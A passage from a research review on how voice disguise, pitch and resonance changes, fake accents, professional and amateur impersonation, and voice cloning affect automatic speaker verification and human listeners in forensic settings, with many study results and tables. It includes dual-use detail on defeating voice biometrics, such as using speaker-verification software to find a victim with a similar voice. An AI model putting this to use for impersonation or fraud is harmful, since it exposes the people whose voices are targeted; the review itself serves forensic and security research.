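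Hughes and colleagues' evidence for this comes mainly from one phonetician. In the high-pitch condition, he had the highest pitch of the six, the largest rise from his modal voice and the highest Cllr, and he had raised his larynx to reach that pitch. At least two of the others said they had tried to raise their pitch only by making their vocal folds vibrate faster. Among the other five, the rise in f0 had no clear relation to Cllr. Wormald and colleagues describe a similar contrast in raw scores, but it comes from the same man and the same collection of recordings, so it isn't independent confirmation. Because he had both the highest pitch and a raised larynx, his results can't separate the effects of the two.

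Formants didn't predict the Finnish scores better than f0 did, although they should have if larynx movement were the whole explanation. But the comparison was uneven, because f0 is much easier to measure. González Hautamäki and colleagues estimated that about 99% or more of their f0 values were free of the usual tracking errors, whereas the formant values often fell into two separate clusters, particularly in disguised speech, and needed correction. More accurate measurement could therefore have made f0 the better predictor even if its changes were only a side effect and the formant changes were what affected the scores. Among the formants, the third entered the model first for women and the fourth for men. Higher formants generally depend more on the length of the vocal tract than on the vowel being spoken, so this result would be expected if the larynx had moved, but it doesn't prove that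 it did.

### Tests that separate pitch from resonance

Three voice teachers provide a better test, because they can vary pitch and resonance separately. In *Speech After Gender*, Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024) recorded the teachers, who are trans-feminine and help people change how their voices are gendered. Each read six sentences in up to 27 voices, which combined low, medium and high settings of pitch, resonance (the effect of the overall shape of the vocal tract) and weight (how heavy or buzzy the voice sounds).

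Two ECAPA-TDNN networks had EERs of 21.52% and 29.00% on these recordings, compared with less than 1% on VoxCeleb1. The network with the 29.00% EER came from SpeechBrain, the toolkit that FROST-EMA also used. A modern network can therefore still have a high error rate when a skilled speaker changes the whole voice. At the default thresholds, the share of same-speaker pairs that the networks recognised fell towards zero as the two voices' settings grew further apart.

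Netzorg and colleagues don't report how much of this was due to pitch and how much to resonance. But they also trained a classifier to predict a speaker's gender from the embeddings, and they report its results at each setting of pitch and resonance. The table shows how far the predicted probability of "male" fell when the teachers moved either pitch or resonance from low to high. Each range covers the three settings of the other quality.

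| Network | Resonance, low to high | Pitch, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| NeMo | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.19 |

Resonance had about three times as much effect as pitch in the SpeechBrain network, but the two had similar effects in NeMo. The raised larynx can therefore explain much of the disturbance, but pitch also seems to have a separate effect, whose size depends on the network. These effects were measured on gender predictions, not verification scores, and the ratio of three is very rough because it comes from only three speakers, who judged "low" and "high" for themselves.

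High pitch could itself disturb the system because it makes the shape of the spectrum harder to measure. Voiced speech has energy only at multiples of f0. A resonance at 450 hertz falls between multiples at 400 and 500 hertz when f0 is 100 hertz, but between multiples at 300 and 600 when f0 is 300. With the wider spacing, MFCCs give a poorer outline of the resonance even if the vocal tract hasn't moved. González Hautamäki and colleagues mention this effect of high pitch on MFCCs as a possible reason for their result.

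An experiment with single vowels fits this explanation. In *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024), recognition was on average worst for vowels at a steady high pitch and, in almost all the networks, best for vowels whose pitch fell and then rose. As the pitch changes, the multiples of f0 move across the resonances and reveal more of their shape.

Speech synthesis can also separate pitch from creaky voice, which usually lowers it. *Disentangling Pitch and Creak for Speaker Identity Preservation in Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a test with 4,000 synthetic utterances. Adjusting the synthesiser's creak control raised the EER much more when the control also affected pitch than when it was largely independent of pitch. This agrees with the small effect of creaky voice among the phoneticians, and is further evidence that larynx height isn't the only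 factor.

### What happens without any disguise

The Finnish speakers were acting, and a caricature of a child may exaggerate the role of pitch. In *Why Did the x-Vector System Miss a Target Speaker?*, González Hautamäki and Kinnunen (2020) therefore repeated the analysis on VoxCeleb1, which contains recordings of 1,251 celebrities in interviews and other public appearances. They had about 290,000 same-speaker pairs and an x-vector system with an EER of 2.54%. This time they used 23 acoustic features, each summarized by its mean and standard deviation.

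The difference in f0 again ranked first, by a narrow margin. For men, it alone gave a correlation of 0.54 with the scores, the same as voice quality to two decimal places, while the four formants gave between 0.50 and 0.52. For women, f0, voice quality and two of the formants all gave 0.52. Because the model also allowed for each speaker's typical score, even the least useful measurement gave about 0.44, so the correlations vary only within a narrow range.

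The ranking also doesn't account for the number of measurements in each group, which was two for f0 and 24 for the formants, including their bandwidths and amplitudes. According to the model's coefficients, if every measurement shifted by one standard deviation, f0 would lower the score by about 2 points for either sex, and the formants together would lower it by about 5 for men and 8 for women. So f0 matters most as a single measurement, but a change that moves all the formants at once should lower the score more. The phoneticians' results suggest something similar.

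The full model had a correlation of about 0.6 with the scores, which leaves nearly two-thirds of their variation unexplained. Because the videos came from many settings, some of the apparent effect of pitch may be due to noise. People tend to speak louder and higher in noisy places, where the recording is also worse.

Differences in timing contributed very little, as in the phoneticians' fast speech. Xu and colleagues, however, found that speech rate and average formant frequencies were among the strongest correlates of similarity in their neural models. Average f0 was a strong correlate only when both phrases were in English. But their recordings were very short greetings, so differences in rate may partly reflect which greeting a woman was saying. Most of their comparisons were also between different women, so they show which voices the models score as similar more than which changes make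 one person hard to recognise.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues analysed telephone calls by 48 British men and 46 British women, comparing the effect of removing one class of sound at a time with that of removing the same amount of speech at random. For almost every speaker, removing the vowels did the most harm. Vowels made up about 39% of the speech, while nasals, fricatives and the other classes made up only 8% to 10% each. Holding the larynx low changes every vowel, and therefore most of what the system relies on, whereas an accent that alters two vowels and the *r* leaves much of that information in place. In the same calls, long-term f0 and the way the vocal folds vibrated did little to explain which speakers caused poor results.

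### How much of a speaker score is accent?

An imitator changes accent and voice together. Researchers can use software to try to change only the accent and estimate how much it contributes to the disturbance. The experiments so far have used genuine accents and synthetic speech, and no synthesiser keeps the voice entirely unchanged, so their results can't be used as an error rate for human imitators.

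Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, cloned the voices of four Mandarin speakers talking in English and adjusted the synthesiser to give the clones an American accent. They used SpeechBrain's ECAPA-TDNN network to compare each clone with a recording of the real speaker, with a threshold set beforehand on other people. They also repeated the comparison after removing from the embeddings the directions that best separated seven accents.

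| Comparison with the real speaker | Mandarin accent kept | American accent |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, full embedding | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Cosine similarity, accent directions removed | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Accepted as the same speaker, full embedding | 99.1% | 88.1% |
| Accepted as the same speaker, accent directions removed | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Neutralising the accent lowered the similarity by 0.18, and by 0.13 once the accent directions were removed. Yang and Hansen conclude that accent accounts for about a quarter of the fall. The rest would then come from other changes to the voice, and they heard local shifts of pitch and melody in some clones. Results from a smaller version of the synthesiser support this. That version neutralised the accent more thoroughly, but the network accepted only 65% of its clones, or 88% once the accent directions were removed.

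The quarter is only a rough estimate, however. Yang and Hansen worked out the accent directions from 28 people, four for each accent, so those directions must also contain something of the individual voices. After the removal, a classifier for the seven accents got none of them right, when guessing would have got about one in seven. Removing accent alone would have left the results near chance, so the score of zero may be a sign that the removal fitted these particular speakers too closely.

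*PHONOS* (2026) reports a similar fall with a different kind of software, which converts the accent of live speech. The average similarity was 0.86 when the software rebuilt the speech without converting the accent, and 0.72 when it converted the accent using the same target voice. Most of that difference presumably comes from pronunciation, although the conversion may also alter other features of the voice.

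How much a vocal change disturbs the system also depends on which network does the scoring. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning*, reduced the French accent in cloned English speech from 30 speakers and scored the same clones with three networks. Similarity fell by 0.111 with ECAPA-TDNN and by 0.104 with a version of CAM++ trained on VoxCeleb2, a mainly English collection. It fell by only 0.020 with another version of CAM++, trained on 200,000 speakers of Chinese.

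The two versions of CAM++ have the same design, so the training data probably explain much of the gap. A network may learn to use accent to identify people if the speakers in its training data often had different accents and rarely changed them. But the test favoured the Chinese version, because Zheng and colleagues had used it to help choose the voice samples that guided the cloning. With a milder reduction of the accent, seven listeners judged which clones sounded more like the real speaker. A majority chose the reduced accent in 13 comparisons and the full accent in 16, with no majority in the other 31. ECAPA-TDNN still showed a fall of 0.049 at that setting, so it may have been responding to a change in accent that listeners didn't regard as a change of speaker.

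Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners thought the accented speakers' clones sounded less like the originals than the standard speakers' clones did. In the embeddings from three of the five networks, the accented speakers' clones were also significantly further from the originals. But accented speakers varied more from one genuine recording to the next, and once the researchers allowed for that, the difference disappeared in all five networks. An embedding can therefore be a poor measure of whether a clone has kept somebody's accent.

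*Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how well a system could recognise people by accent alone. Voice anonymisation software replaces the sound of a person's voice but often leaves some of the pronunciation. Before anonymisation, a classifier identified the right accent out of 13 for 57% of recordings. Afterwards, it was right for 28% with one program and for only 8%, no better than guessing, with another.

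Bakari and colleagues then tried to recognise speakers in recordings from eight anonymisation programs, using embeddings from a network trained to represent accent and ignore the individual. When both recordings were anonymised, the EERs ranged from 38.6% to 48.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Embeddings that also covered rhythm, melody and speaking style gave lower EERs with every program, from 22.1% to 44.1%. The traces of an accent left after anonymisation can therefore help to recognise a speaker, but they are weak evidence by themselves. Because the programs also damaged the accents, an intact accent would probably be more informative, though thousands of other people may share it.

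## Can a changed voice be mistaken for another person's?

A changed voice can be mistaken for another person's, but disguise alone is rarely enough. The speaker has to sound more like a particular other person, whereas escaping recognition only requires sounding less like themselves. Very few ways of changing a voice make it sound more like a particular person's.

A false acceptance is more dangerous for an innocent suspect than a false rejection, which may let a guilty caller go unrecognised, because it turns somebody else's recording into evidence against the suspect. The caller may have imitated the suspect on purpose, or the disguised voice may resemble the suspect's by chance.

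The results for ordinary disguises are mostly reassuring. In the American experiment, the system accepted no different-speaker pairs at the threshold set on ordinary speech. The raised voices in the Polish test are an exception, but those speakers weren't trying to sound like anyone in particular, so they matched another person's model by chance.

### Professional impersonators

In an early test (Mariéthoz and Bengio, 2005, *Can a Professional Imitator Fool a GMM-Based Speaker Verification System?*), a professional imitator who knew the targets' voices well failed to fool a Gaussian mixture model system, even though listeners couldn't tell the imitations from the real speakers. Knowing the words the target had used helped the imitator significantly, but not enough to fool the system.

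The i-vector systems that followed were somewhat easier to fool. Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2013), in *I-vectors meet imitators*, tested one professional Finnish imitator imitating five public figures. Imitation slightly increased false acceptances, though much less than voice conversion or a played-back recording of the target would. González Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic versus human speaker verification*, reported results for two impersonators. According to a press release on the Finnish research, *Voice impersonators can fool speaker recognition systems* (2017), two professionals imitated eight public figures in all, and fooled both software and listeners for some of them.

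*Detection and Evaluation of human and machine generated speech in spoofing attacks* (Gao, Lian and colleagues, 2020) appears to be the newest test of human impersonators on a neural system. It used YouTube clips of professionals mimicking politicians, and it reports the number of utterances (981 imitated and 1,091 genuine) but not the number of impersonators. The system was a ResNet-34, another kind of embedding network, which processed two-second segments. The table compares the equal error rates (EERs) of both studies, with a threshold fitted to each test.

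| Study | System | EER without imitation | EER with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, 2015 | GMM-UBM | 10.83% | 10.31% |
| Finnish, 2015 | i-vector, cosine | 6.80% | 13.76% |
| Finnish, 2015 | i-vector, PLDA | 4.36% | 7.38% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-34 trained on VoxCeleb1 | 5.06% | 14.95% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-34 trained on VoxCeleb2 | 5.21% | 11.42% |

Imitation roughly doubled the EER of the better ResNet-34, from 5.21% to 11.42%, but the EER understates the risk at a fixed threshold. Gao and colleagues used the same genuine pairs in both tests, so the threshold that rejected 11.42% of them must have been stricter than the one that rejected 5.21%. The stricter threshold still accepted 11.42% of the imitations. A system that kept the threshold set without imitation would therefore have accepted at least that many, and probably more.

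However, the professionals kept some of their own voices. When Gao and colleagues paired one impersonator's impressions of two different politicians, the network still usually classified them as the same speaker, with an EER of 13.30%.

Voice cloning is a different and stronger threat. The same network had an EER above 20% for nine of 13 kinds of synthetic speech. Kato (2026) found in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* that a generic system wrongly matched about half the clones of people outside its database to a voice actor in the database.

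Recent work on human impersonators has concentrated on detecting imitated voices, which doesn't show whether a verification system would accept them. *Utilizing Speaker Profiles for Impersonation Audio Detection* (2024) introduces a collection of impersonations for this purpose, including dubbing, conversation and singing. Zaman and Unoki (2026), in *Spectro-Temporal Modulation Representation Framework for Human-Imitated Speech Detection*, built detectors that analyse how the energy in each frequency band rises and falls. The best detector distinguished imitated from genuine speech more accurately than listeners did. Nobody seems to have published a test of human impersonators on ECAPA-TDNN or a later network.

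### Choosing a target who already sounds similar

Few criminals are professional impersonators, but an amateur can look for a victim with a similar voice. In *Vulnerability of Speaker Verification to Voice Mimicking*, Lau, Wagner and Tran (2004) tested this with two amateurs, a man and a woman. For each, a Gaussian mixture model system picked the closest, an intermediate and the furthest voice of the same sex from a database of 138 people. The amateurs listened to each target reading numbers such as "36-45-89" and repeated them.

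The system accepted up to 15% of one amateur's attempts to imitate the closest voice and up to 35% of the other's, at the threshold that gave the EER for ordinary impostors. Imitating the other targets didn't work. The woman did best in her fourth session, so practice may have helped. But Lau and colleagues don't report how often the system would have accepted the amateurs' natural voices as the closest target, so most of their success may have come from already sounding similar.

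A small Swedish test also suggests that natural resemblance can matter more than imitation. Eriksson, Cepeda and colleagues, in *Robustness of Spectral Moments*, compared a well-known politician with two professional and three amateur imitators, using five samples of one short sound sequence from each voice. Their semi-automatic method attributed three of the five samples of one professional's natural voice to the politician, but only one of the five from his imitation. It attributed none of the politician's own samples to him, so the result is weak evidence.

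In *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019), Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues separated the two effects properly. They recruited six Finns with no training in mimicry, four men and two women, and used an i-vector system to search recordings of 7,365 celebrities for targets. For each participant, it picked the closest, median and furthest voices from the 44 Finnish celebrities, and another three from the rest in the same way. Each participant also imitated two famous people, such as Leonardo DiCaprio or Hillary Clinton.

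The volunteers first read the target's sentences in their own voices. A few days later, they listened to the target as often as they liked and read the same sentences again, imitating the target. Vestman and colleagues then scored both readings against the target, using the i-vector system and a separate x-vector system that stood in for the one under attack. The table shows how much imitation changed the score, which is a log-likelihood ratio, and gives 95% confidence intervals.

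| Target | i-vector system used for the search | x-vector system under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | −9.7 ± 5.2 | −5.2 ± 3.9 |
| Median | +2.2 ± 4.3 | +9.2 ± 3.3 |
| Furthest | +5.9 ± 7.1 | +6.1 ± 4.3 |
| Famous | −7.2 ± 4.3 | −0.5 ± 3.8 |

When speakers imitated the target whose voice was closest to their own, the match got worse. Vestman and colleagues suspect that people overact when they imitate a voice they know well, which could explain the results for famous targets. The results for the closest targets may have a simpler explanation, since most changes to a voice that is already similar will make it less similar.

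Vestman and colleagues say the gains for the median and furthest targets were not statistically significant, although the intervals for the x-vector system exclude zero. Either way, the imitations scored far below genuine recordings of the targets. The volunteers had only one session to imitate each target and nothing to gain from success, so a determined criminal might do better.

The search itself worked well. The voices that the i-vector system ranked as closest to the attacker's also scored highest on the x-vector system. An attacker could therefore use free software to find a victim whose voice someone else's system would also score as similar to the attacker's.

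A chance resemblance becomes more likely as the number of voices grows. If a random stranger has a one in 1,000 chance of passing as a particular person, and the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 strangers will pass. *Voice biometrics security* models this for i-vector and x-vector systems and predicts false alarm rates of up to 98% with 100,000 simulated impostors. An innocent person faces a similar risk if investigators search a large database and treat the best match as a suspect, even if nobody has imitated anyone.

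### What imitators manage to copy

Imitators seem to find timing easier to copy than the resonances of another person's vocal tract. This helps explain why systems based on MFCCs resist imitation better than one might expect.

In *Robustness of prosodic features to voice imitation* (2008), Farrús, Wagner and colleagues tested two professional Catalan impersonators and five politicians. They used 12 measurements of timing, pitch and small irregularities in the voice, and no MFCCs. For each sentence, a program decided whether the impersonator or the politician was speaking. Half of the sentences in each test came from the politicians. The program was wrong on 5% of 100 sentences when the impersonators spoke naturally and on 22% when they imitated.

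Farrús and colleagues also checked whether each imitated sentence was closer to the politician's voice or to the impersonator's natural voice. In speaking rate, 53% of the sentences were closer to the politician, but in average pitch only 34% were. Both impersonators had naturally higher voices than the politicians they imitated, in one case 110 hertz against 81, and in most sentences they didn't lower their pitch enough.

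A conventional Gaussian mixture model made no errors on these voices. That isn't good evidence that such a system resists imitation, because the politicians' recordings came from radio interviews and the impersonators' from separate sessions. The model may have relied on differences between the recordings rather than between the voices.

The untrained Finns also changed their speaking rate the most. Their formants moved closer to the target's in only 14 of 24 speaker-target pairs, and only slightly. Professionals may have more control. *Professional Mimicry* describes an actor who reduced some of the differences between her voice and her targets' by varying her formants, pitch, timing and the way her vocal folds closed. These results are preliminary and concern one person.

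A criminal might also imitate somebody they know. In *Accent Copycats*, a study presented in 2025, Cope and Gibb-Reid asked two close friends aged 20 and 21 to imitate each other in voicemail messages. One, called Luke in the study, had a West Midlands accent, and the other, Andy, had a Manchester accent with some features of Received Pronunciation. Neither had studied linguistics, and each had a recording of the other to work from.

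Cope and Gibb-Reid measured average pitch and the first two formants in the vowels of "fleece", "goose", "foot" and "bath". When the friends imitated each other, their formants changed but hardly moved towards the target's. The average spectra in the French experiment showed the same pattern. Seven people who knew the voices, including Luke and Andy, tried to identify the recordings. The imitations fooled a few of them, and Luke misidentified his own voice. The study had only two speakers and used no verification software, so it can't provide a false acceptance rate.

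### Does a fake accent bring someone closer to its genuine speakers?

If a caller fakes a Russian accent, the police may look for a Russian speaker. An innocent person with a real Russian accent would then be at greater risk if the software also scored the two voices as more alike.

Two findings give some reason to expect this. In the English-test recordings described earlier, impostors were harder to reject when they shared the genuine speaker's native language. Reuter and Jessen found a similar effect when two people spoke the same language, but its size depended on the language. Two women speaking English averaged a score of 0.121, compared with 0.068 to 0.087 when one spoke English and the other another language. Two women speaking Russian averaged 0.293, and the score was still 0.245 when one of them spoke Croatian instead and 0.234 when one spoke Czech.

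The network's training data was mainly in English and included little Russian. The network may therefore be more likely to mistake one speaker for another when both speak in a way that was rare in that data. It is uncertain whether this applies to accents, because two people speaking the same language share much more than an accent.

A fake accent may also lack the cues that genuine speakers share, as the Swedish imitators' English accents did. The imitators' voices might move closer to those of other Swedes faking an English accent than to those of English people.

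Hopponen and colleagues did not test this, but FROST-EMA contains suitable recordings of Finnish spoken by both Russian speakers and Finns imitating a Russian accent. A researcher could compare each Finn's normal and accented Finnish with the Russian speakers' Finnish, and then with other Finns' normal Finnish. The second comparison would show whether the imitated accent had made the voice more like everyone's or only more like the voices of people with a Russian accent.

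Suppose a Finn's average score against the Russian speakers rises from 0.10 to 0.18 with the fake accent, while the average against other Finns falls from 0.22 to 0.20. The accent has moved the voice towards the Russian group. But if the system's threshold is 0.45, a false match with a typical Russian speaker is still unlikely. The test would therefore also have to count how many pairs scored above a threshold set beforehand on ordinary speech.

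FROST-EMA could serve as a pilot, but it has only 37 same-sex pairs of one Finn and one Russian speaker. A full test would need many more genuine speakers of the accent, because the innocent people most at risk are the few whose voices already resemble the imitator's.

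## Can listeners and phoneticians recognise a disguised voice or a fake accent?

Untrained listeners often fail to recognise a disguised speaker. They detect fake accents only a little more often than chance, unless the accent is their own. Phoneticians can draw on more evidence, but most of the tests used lay listeners, so it is uncertain how much better an expert would do.

Recognising a speaker and noticing a disguise are separate abilities. A listener can hear that a caller is using falsetto without knowing who the caller is. If a caller fakes an accent well, the listener may not notice the disguise and may assume the caller belongs to the wrong group of people.

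### Recognising the speaker

The highest error rate comes from a Chinese test with very short recordings. *Human and Machine Speaker Recognition Based on Short Trivial Events* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2017) used recordings of 75 people saying short sentences, once normally and once disguising their voices as well as they could. Listeners heard two clips of about two and a half seconds each and decided whether the same person had spoken both. They knew that some clips were disguised. In the 198 trials that counted, both clips came from the same person, although one could be disguised. Listeners wrongly said the speakers were different in 94 of these trials, or 47%.

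The listeners' error rate is a false rejection rate, because only same-speaker pairs counted. Two software systems had equal error rates (EERs) of 24% to 35% on the same collection, depending on the scoring method. The software may well have been more accurate, but the figures aren't directly comparable. A listener who answers "different" whenever in doubt will reject many same-speaker pairs and accept few different-speaker pairs, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the listeners mistook two people for one.

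In a smaller experiment, reported in *Acoustic characteristics of disguised speech* (Smith, Mason and colleagues, 2019), 13 people chose their own disguises. Inexperienced listeners were largely inaccurate at matching the disguised recordings to the normal ones. Their correct matches tended to be between recordings with a similar speaking rate and pitch, which were among the features the speakers had changed the most. The third formant was a useful clue to identity, but the listeners seem to have made little use of it.

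The French speakers who tried both disguise and impersonation were easier to recognise. Delvaux and colleagues played pairs of sentences to 23 listeners, who rated how strongly they agreed that the same person had spoken both. The listeners were right 78% of the time, wrong 8% of the time and undecided the rest of the time. They made no errors when both sentences came from the same person's ordinary voice. Most of their errors were mistaking one speaker for two when one sentence was disguised or an imitation.

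This 78% covers ordinary voices as well as altered ones, so it overstates how well the listeners recognised people in disguise. All the speakers also read the same sentence, which makes voices easier to compare than in most criminal cases. Imitation caused few additional false acceptances, because the listeners confused some pairs of speakers about as often when neither was imitating the other.

González Hautamäki and colleagues report that the Finnish listeners also had difficulty matching people's ordinary voices with their imitations of old people and children. According to *Voice impersonators can fool speaker recognition systems*, imitating a child's voice made both listeners and software perform worse. In the American pilot, very few listeners did as well as the software on disguised voices. Together, these results give no reason to expect untrained listeners to succeed where software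 fails.

### Listeners and software on ordinary voices

The largest comparison of listeners with a neural system used undisguised speech. *Human and automatic voice comparison with regionally variable speech samples* (Hughes, Llamas and Kettig, 2025) tested 896 British listeners and an x-vector program, Phonexia Voice Inspector. The recordings were 10 to 11 seconds long and came from men with Newcastle, Middlesbrough or standard southern accents. The 45 same-speaker and 75 different-speaker pairs each consisted of a telephone-quality recording and a studio recording of a mock police interview.

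Each listener judged eight pairs, rating how similar the two voices were and how typical the first was of its accent. Hughes and colleagues combined about 60 people's ratings for each pair into a single score and calibrated the results. The pooled listeners had an EER of 23.55% and a Cllr of 0.75, compared with 10.88% and 0.48 for the software. Individual listeners' EERs ranged from 0% to 100%. With uncalibrated scores and a threshold at a likelihood ratio of 1, individual listeners on average rejected 61% of same-speaker pairs and accepted 22% of different-speaker pairs.

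Listeners can outperform software on short recordings. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Afshan, Kreiman and Alwan in which 30 listeners heard three-second clips. The listeners had an EER of 6.96% on read speech, against 14.35% for an x-vector system. When the two clips were in different speaking styles, a much smaller change than a disguise, the listeners and the software performed about equally well.

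The British results don't show how listeners and software would compare on disguised voices, because nobody in that experiment changed their voice or spoke in more than one accent. Listeners and software also seem to rely on different information, so a disguise could affect them differently.

The pairs that combined a Newcastle speaker with a Middlesbrough speaker show this best. When both men used strongly local pronunciations, the pooled listeners and the software each got only one of 15 pairs wrong. When the local features were weak or absent, the listeners got five of 15 wrong and the software got two wrong. The listeners appear to have treated an obvious difference in accent as almost conclusive evidence that the speakers were different.

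In that experiment, they were right to do so. But a suspect who fakes an accent creates this kind of difference, so a convincing imitation might mislead listeners more than it misleads software. The opposite might be true of a lowered larynx, which greatly impairs the software but leaves the accent intact. Testing this would require an experiment that gives listeners and software the same disguised recordings.

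Listeners might still improve the software's result. Hughes and colleagues selected the 58 people with an EER of 0% and combined their scores with the software's. This lowered the Cllr from 0.37 to 0.277 on the 104 pairs these people had heard. However, selecting these people required knowing the correct answers. When the researchers instead chose people who had done well in other parts of the experiment, the improvement disappeared, so laboratories don't yet know how to find such listeners in advance.

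### Noticing that a voice is disguised

Delvaux and colleagues also played single sentences to their 23 listeners and asked whether each voice was disguised. This was harder than comparing two recordings. They were right 57% of the time, undecided 23% of the time and wrong 19% of the time. Two-thirds of the sentences were disguises or imitations, so a listener who always answered "disguised" would have been right more often.

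In about four in five of their errors, the listeners took a disguised voice for an ordinary one. If they judged every sentence equally often, they missed roughly 23% of the disguised voices and wrongly suspected 12% of the ordinary ones. The speakers had tried to keep their disguises from being noticed, as a careful criminal would. An examiner who has only the questioned recording may therefore not notice that the voice is disguised.

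The Finnish age test suggests that listeners can sometimes see through a disguise if they know about it. González Hautamäki and colleagues told 91 listeners that every recording contained acting and asked them to estimate both the speaker's real age and the age the speaker was imitating. When speakers imitated the elderly, listeners judged the imitated age to be about 19 years above the speaker's own for women and 25 for men. But for most speakers, the estimates of real age were similar to those for the ordinary voice. An approximate age is still far from enough to identify someone.

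The difficulty of noticing disguise may also partly explain why police estimates of its frequency differ so much. Pettinato (2020) suggests this in *Detection of disguised speech in forensic science by humans and automatic systems*, after comparing the German figures with a French gendarmerie estimate of only 2.5%.

### Who can detect a fake accent

The best evidence on fake accents concerns native accents of English. Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, recorded people from seven accent groups in Britain and Ireland speaking in their own accents and imitating one another's. They mixed the most convincing imitations with an equal number of genuine recordings. Each recording lasted about two seconds. Across 12,290 responses, listeners correctly judged whether the accent was real 62% of the time, compared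 with 50% for guessing.

A follow-up with the same title, by Goodman and Foley (2025), collected 28,100 responses from 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. About 55% of the answers were correct. People who spoke one of the seven accents judged recordings in their own accent, and got between 64% and 71% right. The table gives the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

| Accent | Other listeners, 2024 | Listeners with that accent, 2024 | Listeners with that accent, 2025 |
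|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 48–71% | 66–85% | 71–81% |
| Dublin | 46–68% | 62–80% | 71–80% |
| Belfast | 59–76% | 68–83% | 62–75% |
| North-east England | 52–73% | 66–84% | 40–66% |
| Bristol | 48–70% | 50–75% | 52–78% |
| Essex | 52–73% | 50–70% | 46–69% |
| Received Pronunciation | 42–64% | 51–67% | 50–60% |

People from Glasgow and Dublin were clearly better than outsiders at judging their own accents in both experiments, but speakers of Received Pronunciation were not. The 2025 result for north-east England comes from only five listeners, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one.

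Goodman and colleagues suggest that centuries of tension between groups made people in places such as Glasgow and Belfast more alert to outsiders. A simpler explanation may be that Received Pronunciation is easier to imitate well, because almost everybody in Britain hears it regularly. The researchers reply that nothing about the Glasgow, Dublin and Belfast accents seems to make them unusually difficult to fake. But the experiments can't fully separate the listener's ability from the quality of the imitation, because people who spoke one of the accents judged only that accent. A Glaswegian and a speaker of Received Pronunciation, for example, never heard the same recordings.

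Even the better listeners provide only weak evidence. If a listener correctly identifies 62% of real accents and 62% of fake ones, their verdict that an accent is fake has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. At 75%, the ratio is 3. Such a verdict could prompt an examiner to look more closely, but it couldn't establish that a caller was pretending.

Hearing more speech probably helps listeners. Goodman and colleagues cite work by Hoskin and Foulkes on language tests for asylum seekers, which use longer samples. Syrians, with or without training in linguistics, were roughly 90% to 100% accurate in judging whether speakers were authentic. Linguists from elsewhere correctly rejected about 85% to 88% of the false claims, no more than untrained native speakers who were not Syrian. Knowing the accent from childhood therefore seems to have helped more than training.

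The best judge of an imitated *foreign* accent is less obvious. For a Russian accent in Finnish, the equivalent of the Glaswegian listener is a Russian speaker who has learned Finnish. That listener may know which mistakes Russians actually make, whereas a native Finn may share the imitator's stereotype. The Swedish pilot study fits this idea, because all three imitators failed to copy a habit of the real Englishman that Swedes may not notice. But the British and Irish experiments didn't test foreign accents, so their percentages may not apply.

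### Detecting altered recordings

Pettinato found that people were much better than software at detecting altered recordings, but the thesis tested only electronic alterations (replayed recordings, synthetic speech and voice conversion), not human disguise. Volunteers judged whether each recording was authentic or altered and rated their confidence. Their equal error rate (EER) was 10%. A Gaussian mixture model detector had an EER of 35% with one set of training data and 46%, which is close to guessing, with another.

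We can learn little from either result about a person faking an accent, because an electronic alteration can leave clicks, unnatural rhythm or the sound of a loudspeaker, which a human disguise does not produce. The result is also dated for electronic alterations, since synthetic voices have improved greatly since 2020 and the detector was of an old type even then. Zaman and Unoki's detector did better than listeners at detecting human impersonation. Whether listeners or detectors do better therefore depends on the alteration and the detector.

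### Do an expert's measurements survive disguise?

Phoneticians usually combine careful listening with measurements of pitch, formants and voice quality, so they don't have to rely on a general impression of the voice. If disguise changed these measurements predictably, an examiner could infer the speaker's ordinary voice from the disguised one.

Houzar, Nechanský and Skarnitzl, in *The Effect of Targeted Voice Manipulations on Long-Term Acoustic Characteristics*, tested deliberate voice changes under favourable conditions. Ten Czech men with phonetic training read a text in their ordinary voices and then with each of 15 manipulations, such as rounding the lips, closing the jaw or speaking breathily. They repeated any passage in which they lost the intended posture. The researchers kept the best version of each sentence and measured pitch, the first three formants and several aspects of voice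 quality.

They expected articulation to affect mainly the formants and changes in the vocal folds to affect mainly voice quality. But every manipulation except creaky voice shifted the formants, including those that should have involved only the vocal folds. Breathy voice lowered the first formant and raised the second and third. The voice also measured as more regular, although breathiness normally adds noise. The speakers were trying to change one feature at a time, but the muscles of the throat, tongue and soft palate are connected, so other features changed too.

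Rounded lips, breathy voice and a blocked-nose quality all lowered the first formant, so a low value in a threatening call could come from any of them, or from a man whose first formant is always low. Without knowing how the caller changed his voice, and by how much, an examiner can't tell how much to add to the measured value to estimate his normal one. Houzar and colleagues conclude that inferring a person's habitual values from a disguised recording isn't realistic.

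The third formant, which Smith and colleagues found useful, was relatively stable, but it shifted consistently in five of the 15 manipulations, including lip-rounding, a closed jaw and breathy voice. It may still help to identify a speaker who has changed only their pitch, but an examiner would first have to establish that the speaker changed nothing else.

Some disguises may be more predictable than others. In a project on Finnish speech, summarised in the Kone Foundation's *Identifying stable and changing acoustic features in intentional voice change*, people changed their voices systematically when imitating a child, for example in how far apart their vowels were, but more variably when imitating an old person. A correction that works for one disguise may therefore fail for another.

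### Is there a stable measure of pitch?

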